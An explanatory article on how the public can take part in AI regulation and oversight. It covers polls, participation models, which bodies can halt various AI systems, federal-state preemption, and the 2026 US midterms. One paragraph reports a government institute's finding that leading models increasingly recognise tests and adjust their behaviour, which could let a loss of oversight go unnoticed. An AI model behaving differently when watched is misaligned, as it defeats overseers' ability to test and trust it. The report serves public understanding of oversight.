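# Public participation in AI regulation and the oversight of AI deployment

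## What oversight of AI means and how the public can take part

Public participation in AI regulation is the part that people outside government and the AI industry play in deciding what rules AI must follow. They can vote for candidates, sign a petition for a ballot measure, write to an agency that is drafting a rule, or serve on a citizens' assembly, a group of residents chosen by lot to study an issue and make recommendations. A few AI companies have also asked the public what rules their models should follow. Oversight of AI deployment starts later, once a system is in use in a hospital, a police force or a phone app. It means watching what an AI system or its maker does, with the standing to judge it and the power to have it changed or stopped. People often use the word "oversight" for much less than that, sometimes for watching alone.

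### The four parts of oversight

Whoever oversees an AI system needs information about it, independence from those who build or run it, and the power to act, and must answer to the people the system affects.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes a hospital tool that reads CT scans of the head, marks regions of possible bleeding and scores the probability. Clinicians decide what to do about the marks. A senior radiologist audits those decisions, and a safety officer watches for drift, a gradual change in how well the tool performs. The radiologist needs information, such as a record of what the tool marked and what it missed. She also needs the power to get the tool fixed or switched off if she finds a run of missed bleeds, because otherwise she can do little more than observe the failures.

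Gaube and colleagues define oversight as people monitoring a system and intervening when professional judgement, set criteria or the law calls for it. To intervene, people need enough understanding to see that something is wrong and enough control to do something about it. An organisation that makes people responsible for preventing harm but gives them no means of preventing it creates an illusion of human control.

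That definition suits staff who supervise a system at work, but it leaves out independence and accountability to the public, which public oversight needs. A company's own safety team may know more about a model than anyone else and be able to shut it down, but the company pays the team's wages and loses money when the team stops a launch. An independent panel of experts has less of that conflict, but its members can still have the wrong priorities, and these go uncorrected if the people affected can't question or replace them. Oversight is democratic when the overseers answer to the affected public, directly or through elected officials.

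Oversight of AI comes in degrees. Someone judging a claimed form of oversight will learn less from its label than from asking what the overseer can see without the company's permission, who pays it, what it can order, and who can remove it.

### Rules, enforcement and watching

Making a rule, enforcing it and watching a system in use are separate jobs, usually done by different people. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems. Legislators wrote that rule, and regulators enforce rules like it by investigating companies and punishing breaches, but neither group watches the system while it runs.

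Oversight of AI takes place over different timescales. In Gaube and colleagues' proposed scheme, a radiologist corrects an error in one patient's report immediately, while a designer notices over a longer period that performance is slipping across many patients and retrains the tool. A compliance officer may use patient reports to demand retraining on legal grounds. Oversight of advanced general models is somewhat different. In *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, the AI Security Institute, a British government body that studies and tests such models, lists auditing a model before release, monitoring it during use and investigating incidents afterwards.

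Ordinary people mainly influence how AI rules are written and have very little influence over how compliance is monitored. A campaigner who wins a good rule still has to find out who would notice if someone broke it.

It also helps to know which company developed an AI model and which deployed it. The developer builds the model, and the deployer puts it to use. Some companies do both, as when a developer runs its own chatbot. The two are often different, though, because few organisations have the money and expertise to build a leading model, while one finished model can serve thousands of hospitals, banks and employers. The developer knows how it trained and tested the model but may never see what a particular bank does with it, while the bank sees the loan decisions but usually cannot look inside the model or retrain it. A customer will probably take a complaint about a refused loan to the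 bank, which can stop using the model but may be unable to fix it.

### The chain from voter to AI system

In a representative democracy, the public controls AI through a series of steps, any of which can fail. Voters elect legislators, legislators pass laws and empower an agency, the agency holds companies to the law, and the companies control their systems.

Voters have less influence over legislators when they hold a view but do not vote on it. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reported a poll of 3,008 registered voters from May and June 2026, in which 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, while 6% put AI among their two top issues. A legislator can disappoint such voters with little risk of losing their votes. Money can also weaken voters' influence. *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm* (Birnbaum, 2026) reported that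 the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, put tens of millions of dollars into the 2026 US midterm elections to elect AI-friendly candidates and lobby for light regulation. Some voters also see nobody worth choosing. About four in ten Americans trust neither main party on AI, according to a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, published in the Los Angeles Times as *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

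Oversight can fail between legislator and agency if a law never passes, or if it gives an agency duties but no staff, money or access to company records. Even a well-funded agency needs people who understand AI, and Aaronson and Moreno (2025) point out in *Lost in Translation* that officials rely on academics and business leaders who often have a direct interest in whether and how governments regulate it. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February and found that 67% had little or no confidence that their government could regulate AI, as reported in the University of Georgia's *Pew Study Finds Americans Fear AI’s Societal Impact*. In Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the United States had the lowest trust of any country in its own government to regulate AI responsibly, at 31%, compared with a global average of 54% and 81% in Singapore. These figures measure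 trust, not performance, but people who expect nothing from an agency are unlikely to write to it.

When a company's duties are voluntary, an agency has little to enforce unless a law backs them. President Trump described a voluntary pledge in September 2026, when he met technology leaders at the White House and said that they had signed a "constitution" to police themselves, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

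Finally, companies may not know what their own systems are doing. The AI Security Institute interviewed 25 experts and identified more than twenty ways current methods of monitoring AI models could degrade. Some pressures are already visible, since leading models increasingly recognise tests and adjust their behaviour. The institute judges that existing methods largely work well for today's systems, but warns that some loss of oversight could go unnoticed because developers do not routinely track the properties those methods depend on. Unlike the other failures of oversight, this one can happen even when the law is good and the company intends to obey it.

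News of a failure also has to travel back up the chain, because voters cannot punish a legislator for a weak law if they never hear what happened under it. Several forms of participation let people bypass a weak link. A ballot measure goes around the legislature, a public comment goes straight to the agency, and a company can ask the public directly for input on its rules.

### How much influence: the participation spectrum

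Participation can mean anything from reading a leaflet to casting a binding vote. The usual scale for distinguishing these forms is the five-step spectrum from the International Association for Public Participation, a body for people who run participation exercises. Each step has a goal and a promise to the public. Aaronson and Moreno used the spectrum to assess how governments consult people about AI.

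The lowest level of participation is to *inform* people, which means giving them balanced and objective information about a problem and the options, but no say in the decision. A developer does this when it publishes its safety-test results for a new model, provided that it includes the bad results.

To *consult* is to ask for feedback on an analysis, on alternatives or on a decision. In 2024 a US agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, asked for comments on AI models whose parameters anyone can download, and it received 326. Consulting includes a promise to tell people how their input influenced the decision. Aaronson and Moreno studied the US consultation and others in Australia and Colombia, and found that none of the three governments had set up a way to do this.

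To *involve* people, the organiser works with them throughout, so that the alternatives reflect their concerns. Australia partly did this in 2023. As well as collecting 510 written submissions on responsible AI, its industry department held a virtual town hall with 345 participants and a series of smaller roundtables. Such discussions can count as involvement only if they continue while the organiser develops the options and the organiser reports back.

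*Collaborate* means working with the public as a partner on each aspect of the decision, including the choice of the preferred solution. The AI developer Anthropic and a non-profit, the Collective Intelligence Project, tried something close to this in 2023, when about 1,000 Americans proposed and voted on principles for a chatbot. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the result, but the company still decided what to do with the model.

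To *empower* the public is to let it make the final decision, with the promise "We will implement what you decide." California's voters used this power in 2020 when they passed Proposition 24, a privacy law that created a state agency and required it to write rules on automated decision-making. Although the vote was binding, it left the details to the agency's officials.

The spectrum descends from a harsher scheme, the eight-rung ladder in Sherry Arnstein's "A Ladder of Citizen Participation" (1969). Arnstein, who had advised the US government on citizen participation in its urban programmes, classed manipulation and therapy as non-participation, and informing, consultation and placation as tokenism. She counted only partnership, delegated power and citizen control as citizen power. Her ladder is more useful than the spectrum for spotting sham participation. The later spectrum treats every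 step as legitimate as long as the organiser keeps the promise that goes with it, so it is more useful for holding the organiser to that promise.

### Why people affected are thought to deserve a say

The all-affected principle in political theory holds that people whose interests a decision affects should have some part in making it. It has particular force for AI because the people a system affects are often not its customers. A prisoner seeking parole, for example, cannot choose a board that uses different software. In Rutgers University's survey *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, 72% of US adults had used a major AI tool, but fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision on hiring, loans, college admission or parole without human supervision.

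Aaronson and Moreno argue for public consultation on practical grounds. They say it can build trust and legitimacy, may produce better policy, and offers some counterweight to experts with a stake in the outcome. The principle that people affected by AI should have a say in it is hard to apply literally, because a widely used model affects people in nearly every country and most of them can't vote where its developer is based. Critics also doubt that the public knows enough to decide, which citizens' assemblies test in practice.

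### What the public says it wants

Americans fairly consistently told pollsters in 2026 that AI development should slow down and that the government should do more about AI. In an AP-NORC poll that the Los Angeles Times reported in October, 64% said AI was developing "too fast", 27% said "about right" and 8% said "too slow". Roughly three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans chose "too fast". About eight in ten Americans said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

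Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 86% of respondents supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, while 9% were opposed. When asked "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" (quoted in Roser, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, 2026), 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. The poll surveyed 1,202 adults and had a margin of error of 3.5 percentage points (Al-Ahed News, *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI’s Potential Threat to Humanity*).

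Many of that 73% evidently worry about a catastrophe that they do not expect. Only 27% in Jain's poll thought extinction likely. That is close to the result of an October Ipsos survey of 2,545 adults for ABC News and the Washington Post, in which 33% saw a "high risk" of human extinction from the growth of AI, as The Pulse of NH reported.

Poll results also depend on the answers offered. Pew asked 3,488 adults in June how the growing use of AI in daily life made them feel, and 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% chose the middle option. When Ipsos asked whether AI was good or bad for society, nearly everyone chose a side, with 57% saying bad and 42% saying good. The favourable share can therefore be 9% or 42%, depending on the question and the choices. Roser compared five surveys and found negative views ahead in all of them, which is better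 evidence than any single percentage. He left out polls that recruit from panels anyone can join, which can be unreliable. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 called the Holocaust a myth, but when Pew put the same question to a randomly recruited panel, the figure was 3%.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 US adults in February and March. *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI*, from The Brighter Side of News, reports that 65% said government had done too little to regulate AI, 8% said too much and 26% said about right. Most people also supported specific forms of oversight in Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a July survey of 1,690 adults. In that survey, 89% supported mandatory disclosure of safety-test results, 89% supported independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment, and 80% supported federal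 authority to block a risky system.

Voters are divided over who should oversee AI. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reported a December 2025 poll of 1,001 registered voters in which 28% chose the tech industry itself, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. The industry led narrowly, yet Quinnipiac later found that 74% of Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

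These findings do not describe the world as a whole. *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (Ipsos, 2026), which covers 32 countries, found that people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI on average, while people in Europe and North America were more nervous. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026), a Gallup study, found that optimism outweighed concern across 37 countries.

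An opinion poll, however large, is not itself participation. The pollster picks the questions and the permitted answers, and respondents usually reply alone and on the spot, without hearing evidence or one another. For *Americans on AI, In Their Own Words* (2026), Slingshot Strategies recorded 1,087 adults answering open questions aloud, because multiple choice reduces contradictions and mixed feelings to a single data point. This gives a fuller picture of opinion but gives the speakers no influence over a decision. Politicians do read polls, and exit polls can connect opinions to votes, but nobody who commissions an ordinary survey is obliged to reply to the respondents or change policy. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver interviewed by the Associated Press for its story on the October poll, worried that self-driving trucks would take his job and said of AI, "I really don't have anything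 I can do to control it."

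## Finding out who has authority over an AI system

Who can stop an AI system depends mostly on who is using it, for what purpose and where. The same language model might sort job applications in Denver, chat with a teenager in Madrid and summarise intelligence for an army, and a different body has authority over each use. Someone with a complaint should usually start with the deployer, then look for the law that covers that use, and only then turn to the developer.

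The table shows who has authority over AI systems in the United States in December 2026. Several entries name the state attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, who can sue companies on the public's behalf.

| System | Who writes the rule | Who enforces it | Who can halt the system | Where a citizen starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police face recognition | City council, state legislature or the police themselves | Courts, some civilian boards | Police chief, council, judge | Council member, records request, lawsuit |
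| Hiring tool | Congress and state legislatures | State attorney general, discrimination agencies | Employer, judge | Request to the employer, then a complaint or discrimination claim |
| Companion chatbot | Mostly state legislatures | State attorneys general, Federal Trade Commission | Operator, judge | Complaint to the attorney general, lawsuit |
| New frontier model | A few states, on disclosure and audits | Those states' officials | Before release, the developer alone | State or federal representative |
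| Military targeting software | The military, within limits from Congress | The military, its inspectors, Congress | Commanders, defence secretary, president | Member of Congress |

### Police face recognition

No federal statute sets general rules for police face recognition. A city's use of it may be governed by a state law, a local ordinance or only the police department's policy. A resident can find out which by asking a council member or filing a public-records request for the policy and the software contract. Local politicians can ban the technology, as San Francisco's supervisors did for city departments in 2019. State legislators may be less willing to restrict the police. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Information Technology and Artificial Intelligence*, the state's legislators considered three bills in 2026 to limit police access to data that could identify people,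 and postponed all three indefinitely. One of the bills covered past locations from licence-plate readers.

A police chief can stop using face recognition software immediately. If the chief refuses and the council won't act, the only option left is a lawsuit, which is slow. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 after the software wrongly matched him to a shoplifter. He sued, and in June 2024 the city agreed that its officers would no longer arrest anyone based on a match alone. Before suing, a person in his position has to learn that software produced the match, which police reports may not mention.

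Suing the developer can also work. In 2022 the face recognition company Clearview AI settled a case under Illinois's biometric privacy law, partly by agreeing not to sell its database to the state's police for five years.

### A hiring tool in Colorado

Colorado passed the first broad state AI law in the US in 2024 and replaced it before it took effect. The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), covers automated tools that materially influence important decisions about people, such as whether they get a job, a loan or a school place. Its main duties start on 1 January 2027.

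Suppose an employer in Denver rejects an applicant in February 2027 after software ranked her CV near the bottom. The employer must already have given notice that it uses such a tool, but a prominent public posting is enough. Within 30 days of the decision, it must tell her in plain language what part the tool played and how to request more information, including the tool's name, its developer and the sources of her personal data. She can ask how to correct wrong data, such as a missing degree, but the law gives her no right to have the score changed.

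She can also ask for a person to reconsider the decision. Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) explains that the reviewer must be trained, must have authority to override the decision, and must not simply defer to the software. The employer owes her this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and a large employer with thousands of rejected applicants may well argue that such reviews are not commercially reasonable.

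If the employer ignores her, she can complain to the attorney general, who alone enforces these duties and chooses which complaints to pursue. If a violation looks fixable, the attorney general must normally give the company 60 days to fix it before suing, although knowing or repeated violators can lose that grace period. From January 2028, the attorney general must report each year how many actions the office filed and how many grace periods it offered, which will help show whether the office is enforcing the law.

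The applicant cannot sue under the new law herself, but she can still sue for discrimination under older laws. The new law has courts divide the fault between employer and developer. Before suing under federal law, she would generally have to file a charge with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission within 180 or 300 days, depending on the state. Developers can also face such suits. In May 2025 a federal judge in California let age-discrimination claims proceed as a nationwide collective action against Workday, whose software screens applicants for many employers.

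According to Jones Walker, Colorado's rewrite removed the duty to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, the requirement for annual impact assessments, and the duty to report discrimination to the attorney general within 90 days. Those duties would have made companies look for bias across all applicants. The new law mainly helps individuals after a rejection, and one rejected applicant can rarely see a pattern of bias.

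Enforcement may also start later than 1 January, when companies must begin to comply. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) reports that the state adopted final rules in November, and that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has 28 days from then to ask a federal court to block the law. A court order bars the attorney general from enforcing the law until 14 days after the court rules on that request.

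### A companion chatbot

Companion chatbots are apps designed for ongoing personal conversation, often with a character the user chooses. Most rules specific to them come from states. *Colorado’s Revamped AI Law Charts a New Course* (National Law Review, 2026) includes New York, Colorado, Oregon, Georgia and Nebraska in its survey of chatbot laws, and California also has a chatbot law.

Colorado's Chatbot Safety Act also takes effect on 1 January 2027. Operators will have to estimate users' ages, tell users they are talking to AI, shield teenagers from sexually explicit content and simulated emotional dependence, and have a protocol for users who mention suicide or self-harm. They must also report each year to the attorney general. *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, the attorney general's page on the law, links to a complaint form.

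Attorneys general can act without an AI law because every state already bans deceptive business practices. On 14 October 2026, attorneys general from eight states filed coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI in their own courts. According to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*, they allege that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while speeding up its safety testing. Judges in such cases can order a company to change a product as well as pay. A complaint to a state's lawyers is more useful if it records both what the company promised and what the chatbot did, because the deception lies in the difference between them.

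The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer-protection agency, also takes reports and uses them to decide what to investigate, but it does not resolve individual cases. A family that has suffered serious harm can sue for negligence or over a defective product. In the meantime, only the operator can switch the chatbot off, unless a judge intervenes. The company that runs an app store can also choose to remove the app.

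### A new frontier model

In the United States, the developer decides whether to release a new frontier model, and no agency has to approve it. President Trump signed an executive order around the start of June 2026 that set up voluntary federal reviews of such models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI safety. The Illinois law, signed in July, requires certain large developers to publish a safety framework, report critical incidents to the state and, from 2028, undergo yearly independent audits. Developers risk a penalty if they break these laws, but none of the three laws requires them to get a state's permission before a launch.

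The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026), a bill in Congress, would give the Secretary of Commerce the power to suspend a model's development, release or internal use on finding an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to the text on Rep. Lori Trahan's website. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident involving weapons assistance, certain crimes committed without meaningful human oversight, or loss of control.

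The Secretary of Commerce could issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days on a preliminary judgement, then a final order lasting 90 days, which could be renewed on fresh findings. Violations could cost $10 million a day. An auditor who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary. Members of the public would have no right to apply for an order. Commerce would have to publish final orders but not provisional ones, so a model could be off the market for weeks without an official public explanation.

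A separate bill from July would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of systems it considers capable of catastrophic harm, according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. Until Congress passes such a bill, a citizen who wants a launch stopped can lobby a representative or appeal to the company.

### Whether Washington can override the states

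Most American AI rules so far come from states, and the federal government has been trying for a year to displace some of them. Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law, which lawyers call preemption. Congress can write preemption into a statute. Courts can also find it implied when a company could not obey both laws or when the state law obstructs the purpose of the federal one.

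President Trump tried to limit state AI laws without a new statute. In Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, he directed the attorney general to set up a task force whose only job was to challenge those laws, and he made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for part of a federal broadband grant. Attorney General Pam Bondi justified the policy in a January Department of Justice memo, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), by saying that fifty different sets of rules make compliance harder, particularly for start-ups.

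The task force cannot cancel a state law. According to an analysis on Mondaq, a site that carries law firms' articles, the Commerce Department must first refer the law, the Justice Department must sue and a court must block it. This autumn the Justice Department merged the original AI Litigation Task Force, with its staff and open cases, into a new Super Intelligence Task Force, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*. The new body has a wider job, and National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) puts much of its emphasis on misuse of AI by foreign states and criminals.

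No court has yet ruled in these lawsuits that federal law overrides a state AI law. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reported that the Justice Department joined xAI's case against Colorado's original act in April, arguing that the act forced companies to build "woke DEI ideology" into their products. Colorado replaced the act before any judge decided the case.

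In Minnesota, xAI is challenging a ban on "nudification" tools, which generate realistic nude images of people from ordinary photographs. The Justice Department filed a statement supporting xAI there too, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). In September the judge refused to suspend the ban, mainly because xAI had waited three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. xAI appealed. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* lists the legal theory as free speech, so even the final ruling may do little to clarify preemption.

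The executive order also called for an FTC policy statement. On 1 July the FTC (2026) voted 2 to 0 to propose one, under which a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme." The statement was still a proposal at the end of November. Even a final version would be non-binding guidance that could not create new preemption, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*, a column from a privacy professionals' association. The International Center for Law & Economics told the FTC that it knew of no state AI law that made it impossible for a company to also comply with the FTC Act, which undercuts the most direct argument for implied preemption.

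Federal pressure can affect state AI legislation without a court case. In February the White House wrote to Utah's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a Republican member's frontier safety bill, which had cleared a House committee without dissent. The bill then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

Congress could settle the matter but has so far declined. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes a draft that Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, released in June 2026. It included a three-year freeze on state laws about how developers build models but left states free to regulate how people use them. The two later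 split the draft into separate bills. None had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

The FRONTIER Act, one of those bills, has a narrower preemption clause. Section 9(b) would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in the areas of disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. States would keep their general laws, their rules for deployers and users, and their protections for children. Colorado's hiring rules for employers would probably survive. According to the summary from Trahan's office, the clause is aimed at the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws. A state attorney general could opt in to enforce the federal duties, but would have to pause a case if the US attorney general sued over the same violations.

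On 19 November Trahan proposed changing the clause to "floor preemption", under which federal law would override weaker state laws but not stricter ones. If the federal law gave developers three days to report an incident, a state could require a report within one day but could not allow ten. The proposal leaves open who would decide cases where a state law is stricter in one respect and looser in another, a question raised in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

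Trahan has published an outline of the change but no full text, and Obernolte has not agreed to it. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that she may go ahead without him. If the bill doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January, she would have to reintroduce it in the next one, where Democrats will control both chambers.

Supporters of a single standard point out that a developer sells the same model in every state. Fifty reporting forms for one model would add paperwork without necessarily making it safer, and start-ups have fewer lawyers to fill them in. In Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress’s Hands* (2026), Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that a patchwork of state laws could disrupt innovation. The industry group CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131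 became law. Its estimate that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035 is weaker evidence. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the estimate relies on the group's own assumptions, and that $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI.

Defenders of state laws answer that states act sooner. States passed those 131 laws in one year, while Congress has not yet passed a general AI law. In June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned that companies would use a federal freeze to get other state protections struck down in court. Twenty-six attorneys general from both parties asked Congress in September for federal AI rules that leave state laws in place, according to Crowell & Moring's *State AG News* (2026).

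The two sides are closer on frontier models than their slogans suggest, since many people want federal safety rules but disagree about what to give up for them. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Bullock called the June draft the best federal frontier safety framework yet proposed, but judged it harmful overall as written because it would override so many state laws. A federal minimum that states could exceed would meet much of that objection, but would do little for a company whose main complaint is having to follow several sets of rules.

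### The European Union

The European Union has one general law on AI, the AI Act, but divides its enforcement. The European Commission's AI Office supervises the developers of general-purpose models. National authorities supervise most other systems, and several countries missed the August 2025 deadline for naming theirs.

The EU AI Act is taking effect in stages, and amendments in 2026 delayed the largest one. Bans on certain uses have applied since February 2025, and duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. The AI Office has been able to enforce those duties since August 2026. The rules for high-risk uses such as hiring, originally due in August 2026, now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products such as machinery apply from 2 August 2028.

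Article 85 lets any person or organisation complain to the national authority when they have grounds to believe that someone has broken the Act, even if the system never affected them. The authority must take the complaint into account, but the article does not entitle the complainant to a decision. Article 86 entitles people to an explanation from the deployer when a high-risk system contributed to a decision that seriously affected them. Because the high-risk rules are not yet in force, a rejected job applicant probably can't make much use of Article 86 before December 2027.

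Data-protection law is more useful to that applicant now. It restricts fully automated decisions, and a complainant can take the data-protection authority to court if it leaves a complaint unanswered for three months.

The Act bans police from using live face recognition in public places except for a few purposes, such as finding a missing child, and normally requires a judge or independent authority to approve each use beforehand. Since August 2026, companion chatbots have had to disclose that they are AI.

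A frontier developer needs no prior approval in Europe either, but the AI Office can demand information, test a model, order its developer to restrict or withdraw it, and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover. Under the Act, only companies that build products on a model can file a formal complaint with the AI Office. An individual user can only send information, which officials may or may not pursue.

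### Britain, a country without a general AI law

Britain has left AI to its existing regulators. Someone harmed by an AI system there has to work out which older law applies, and may find that two regulators each cover part of the harm. A job applicant rejected by an AI hiring tool, for example, can bring a discrimination claim to an employment tribunal, or complain to the data-protection regulator about how the employer used her data. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can act against chatbots covered by the Online Safety Act, but it uses individual complaints as evidence and does not settle them.

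Courts can still stop the use of an AI system under older laws. Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident, challenged South Wales Police after their cameras scanned faces while he was shopping and later at a protest. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that the force had acted unlawfully because its policies gave officers too much discretion over whom to look for and where, and because it had not done enough to check the software for racial or sex bias. Bridges won without a statute on face recognition, but he needed legal backing and about two years in court, and the force later resumed using the technology under new policies.

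Britain relies on the cooperation of frontier model developers. The AI Security Institute tests some of their models before release by agreement, but it has no legal power to block a release.

### Military targeting software

Targeting software combines information from sources such as drones, satellites and intercepted signals to suggest what a military should strike. The public has less access to decisions about this software than to decisions about the other four systems. The EU's AI Act excludes systems used only for military purposes, and civilian regulators in Britain and the United States do not supervise strikes.

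The main US rule on autonomous weapons is one the Pentagon wrote for itself. Directive 3000.09, revised in 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Software that only recommends targets, leaving a person to fire, may fall outside the directive's special reviews because it is not a weapon. The laws of war still apply to the strike, but the military lawyers who advise on them work within the same chain of command.

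A commander can stop using the software, and the defence secretary or president can order a commander to stop. Congress can cut its funding, restrict it in the annual defence bill or summon officials to explain it. A citizen's most direct route is therefore a letter to a member of Congress, ideally one on an armed services committee. Anyone can also report wrongdoing to the Pentagon's inspector general, who can investigate and make recommendations but cannot order a system withdrawn. Public-records requests often fail because the government can withhold classified documents.

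Courts seldom help. In 2010 a US federal judge dismissed a suit by the father of Anwar al-Awlaki, an American in Yemen whom the government reportedly planned to kill, partly on the grounds that such decisions belonged to the elected branches. People living where strikes land have even less influence, because they cannot vote in the country that carries them out and often cannot learn whether software helped choose the target.

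Pressure on a supplier has occasionally been partly successful. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against the company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google let its contract expire, but the Pentagon continued the programme with other companies.

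## Voting for candidates on AI policy

A vote for a candidate helps choose who writes AI laws, but legislators can learn little from it about what the voter wants in those laws. Each vote is for a candidate's whole platform. Someone who wants strict AI rules and lower taxes may find no candidate offering both, and the winner cannot tell from the count which issue decided that person's vote.

The US midterm elections of 3 November 2026 are the best test so far of what people can do about AI by voting. Two networks of political committees, both funded largely by people and companies in the AI industry, spent heavily on opposite sides of the debate over AI regulation. Democrats won both chambers of Congress, and dozens of them had campaigned against the tech industry.

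### What the exit poll measured

In NBC's exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial (23%) or major (33%) factor in their vote for Congress (Nazzaro and Frazin, *Voters fiercely reject data centers*). Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) took the result to mean that data centres were a top issue for most voters.

But voters could give that rating to as many issues as they liked. About nine in ten gave it to the cost of living, according to Boston 25 News' *Republicans were punished in the midterms for Trump's economic policies* (2026). If 56% gave that rating to AI and 90% gave it to the cost of living, at least 46% of all voters gave it to both. That is at least four in five of those who gave it to AI, and their answers don't show which of the two issues decided their vote.

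A bigger sample would not solve this. The research firm SSRS surveyed more than 100,000 voters for NBC, the Associated Press and other news organisations, so the sampling error is tiny. PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) reported that, when asked for the single most important issue facing the country, about four in ten voters chose the economy and three in ten chose the state of democracy. At most about three in ten could have chosen AI or any other issue.

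The 56% also includes people who want opposite things. A voter who fears that regulation will let China take the lead in AI could call AI a major factor, and so could one who wants to stop building data centres. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that most Republican voters opposed a data centre in their own community and voted Republican anyway. AI would have decided the election only if it had led enough people to switch parties, or to vote when they otherwise would not have. The exit poll measured neither, and inflation and anger at President Trump could explain a Democratic win on their own.

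Polls from earlier in the year asked different questions from the exit poll, which they seem to contradict. In May, Navigator Research asked 1,500 likely voters in competitive House districts to pick one top priority for Congress, and 1% picked AI (*Navigating the Battlefield Toplines 5.14.26*, 2026). By October, 44% of registered voters told Pew that AI was very important to their vote, according to Hartig's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026). AI ranked 11th of 16 issues, far below the economy at 84%, and mattered more to Democratic voters (54%) than to Republican ones (34%). Worry about AI grew during the year, but a question that allows only one answer nearly always produces a much lower number than one that lets people rate every issue.

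Politicians' beliefs about the election result may matter more than its actual causes. *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (Punchbowl News, 2026) found that in April only 6% of senior congressional staff expected AI or data centres to be among voters' top three issues. After the election, Brad Carson, who leads one of the two AI funding networks, said a Republican's defeat in South Carolina showed that "being pro-data center can't help you" (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*). Carson has an obvious interest in that interpretation, but legislators who accept it will act on it whether or not it is true.

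### Reading a candidate's record

Party labels were a poor guide to AI policy in 2026, so voters who cared about AI had to look at individual candidates. In July, 51% of Americans told Pew that they agreed with neither party's approach, according to Katie Couric Media's *The First Big Poll of the 2026 Midterms Has Landed*.

Congress.gov lists every bill that each sitting member of Congress has sponsored or cosponsored and links to the member's recorded votes. State legislatures run similar sites. A bill's title is rarely enough to judge it by, because a bill with "safety" in its name may also cancel stricter state laws. The official summary is worth reading, and the text is worth searching for "preempt".

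Voters can learn almost nothing from some votes, such as the Senate's 99 to 1 vote against a ban on state AI laws, in which all but one senator voted the same way. The House had not voted on the main frontier AI bills by mid-September, so voters had to rely on cosponsorships, committee votes and public statements. Cosponsoring a bill is weak evidence because a member gives up little by doing it. A committee vote against the member's own party leaders is much stronger evidence.

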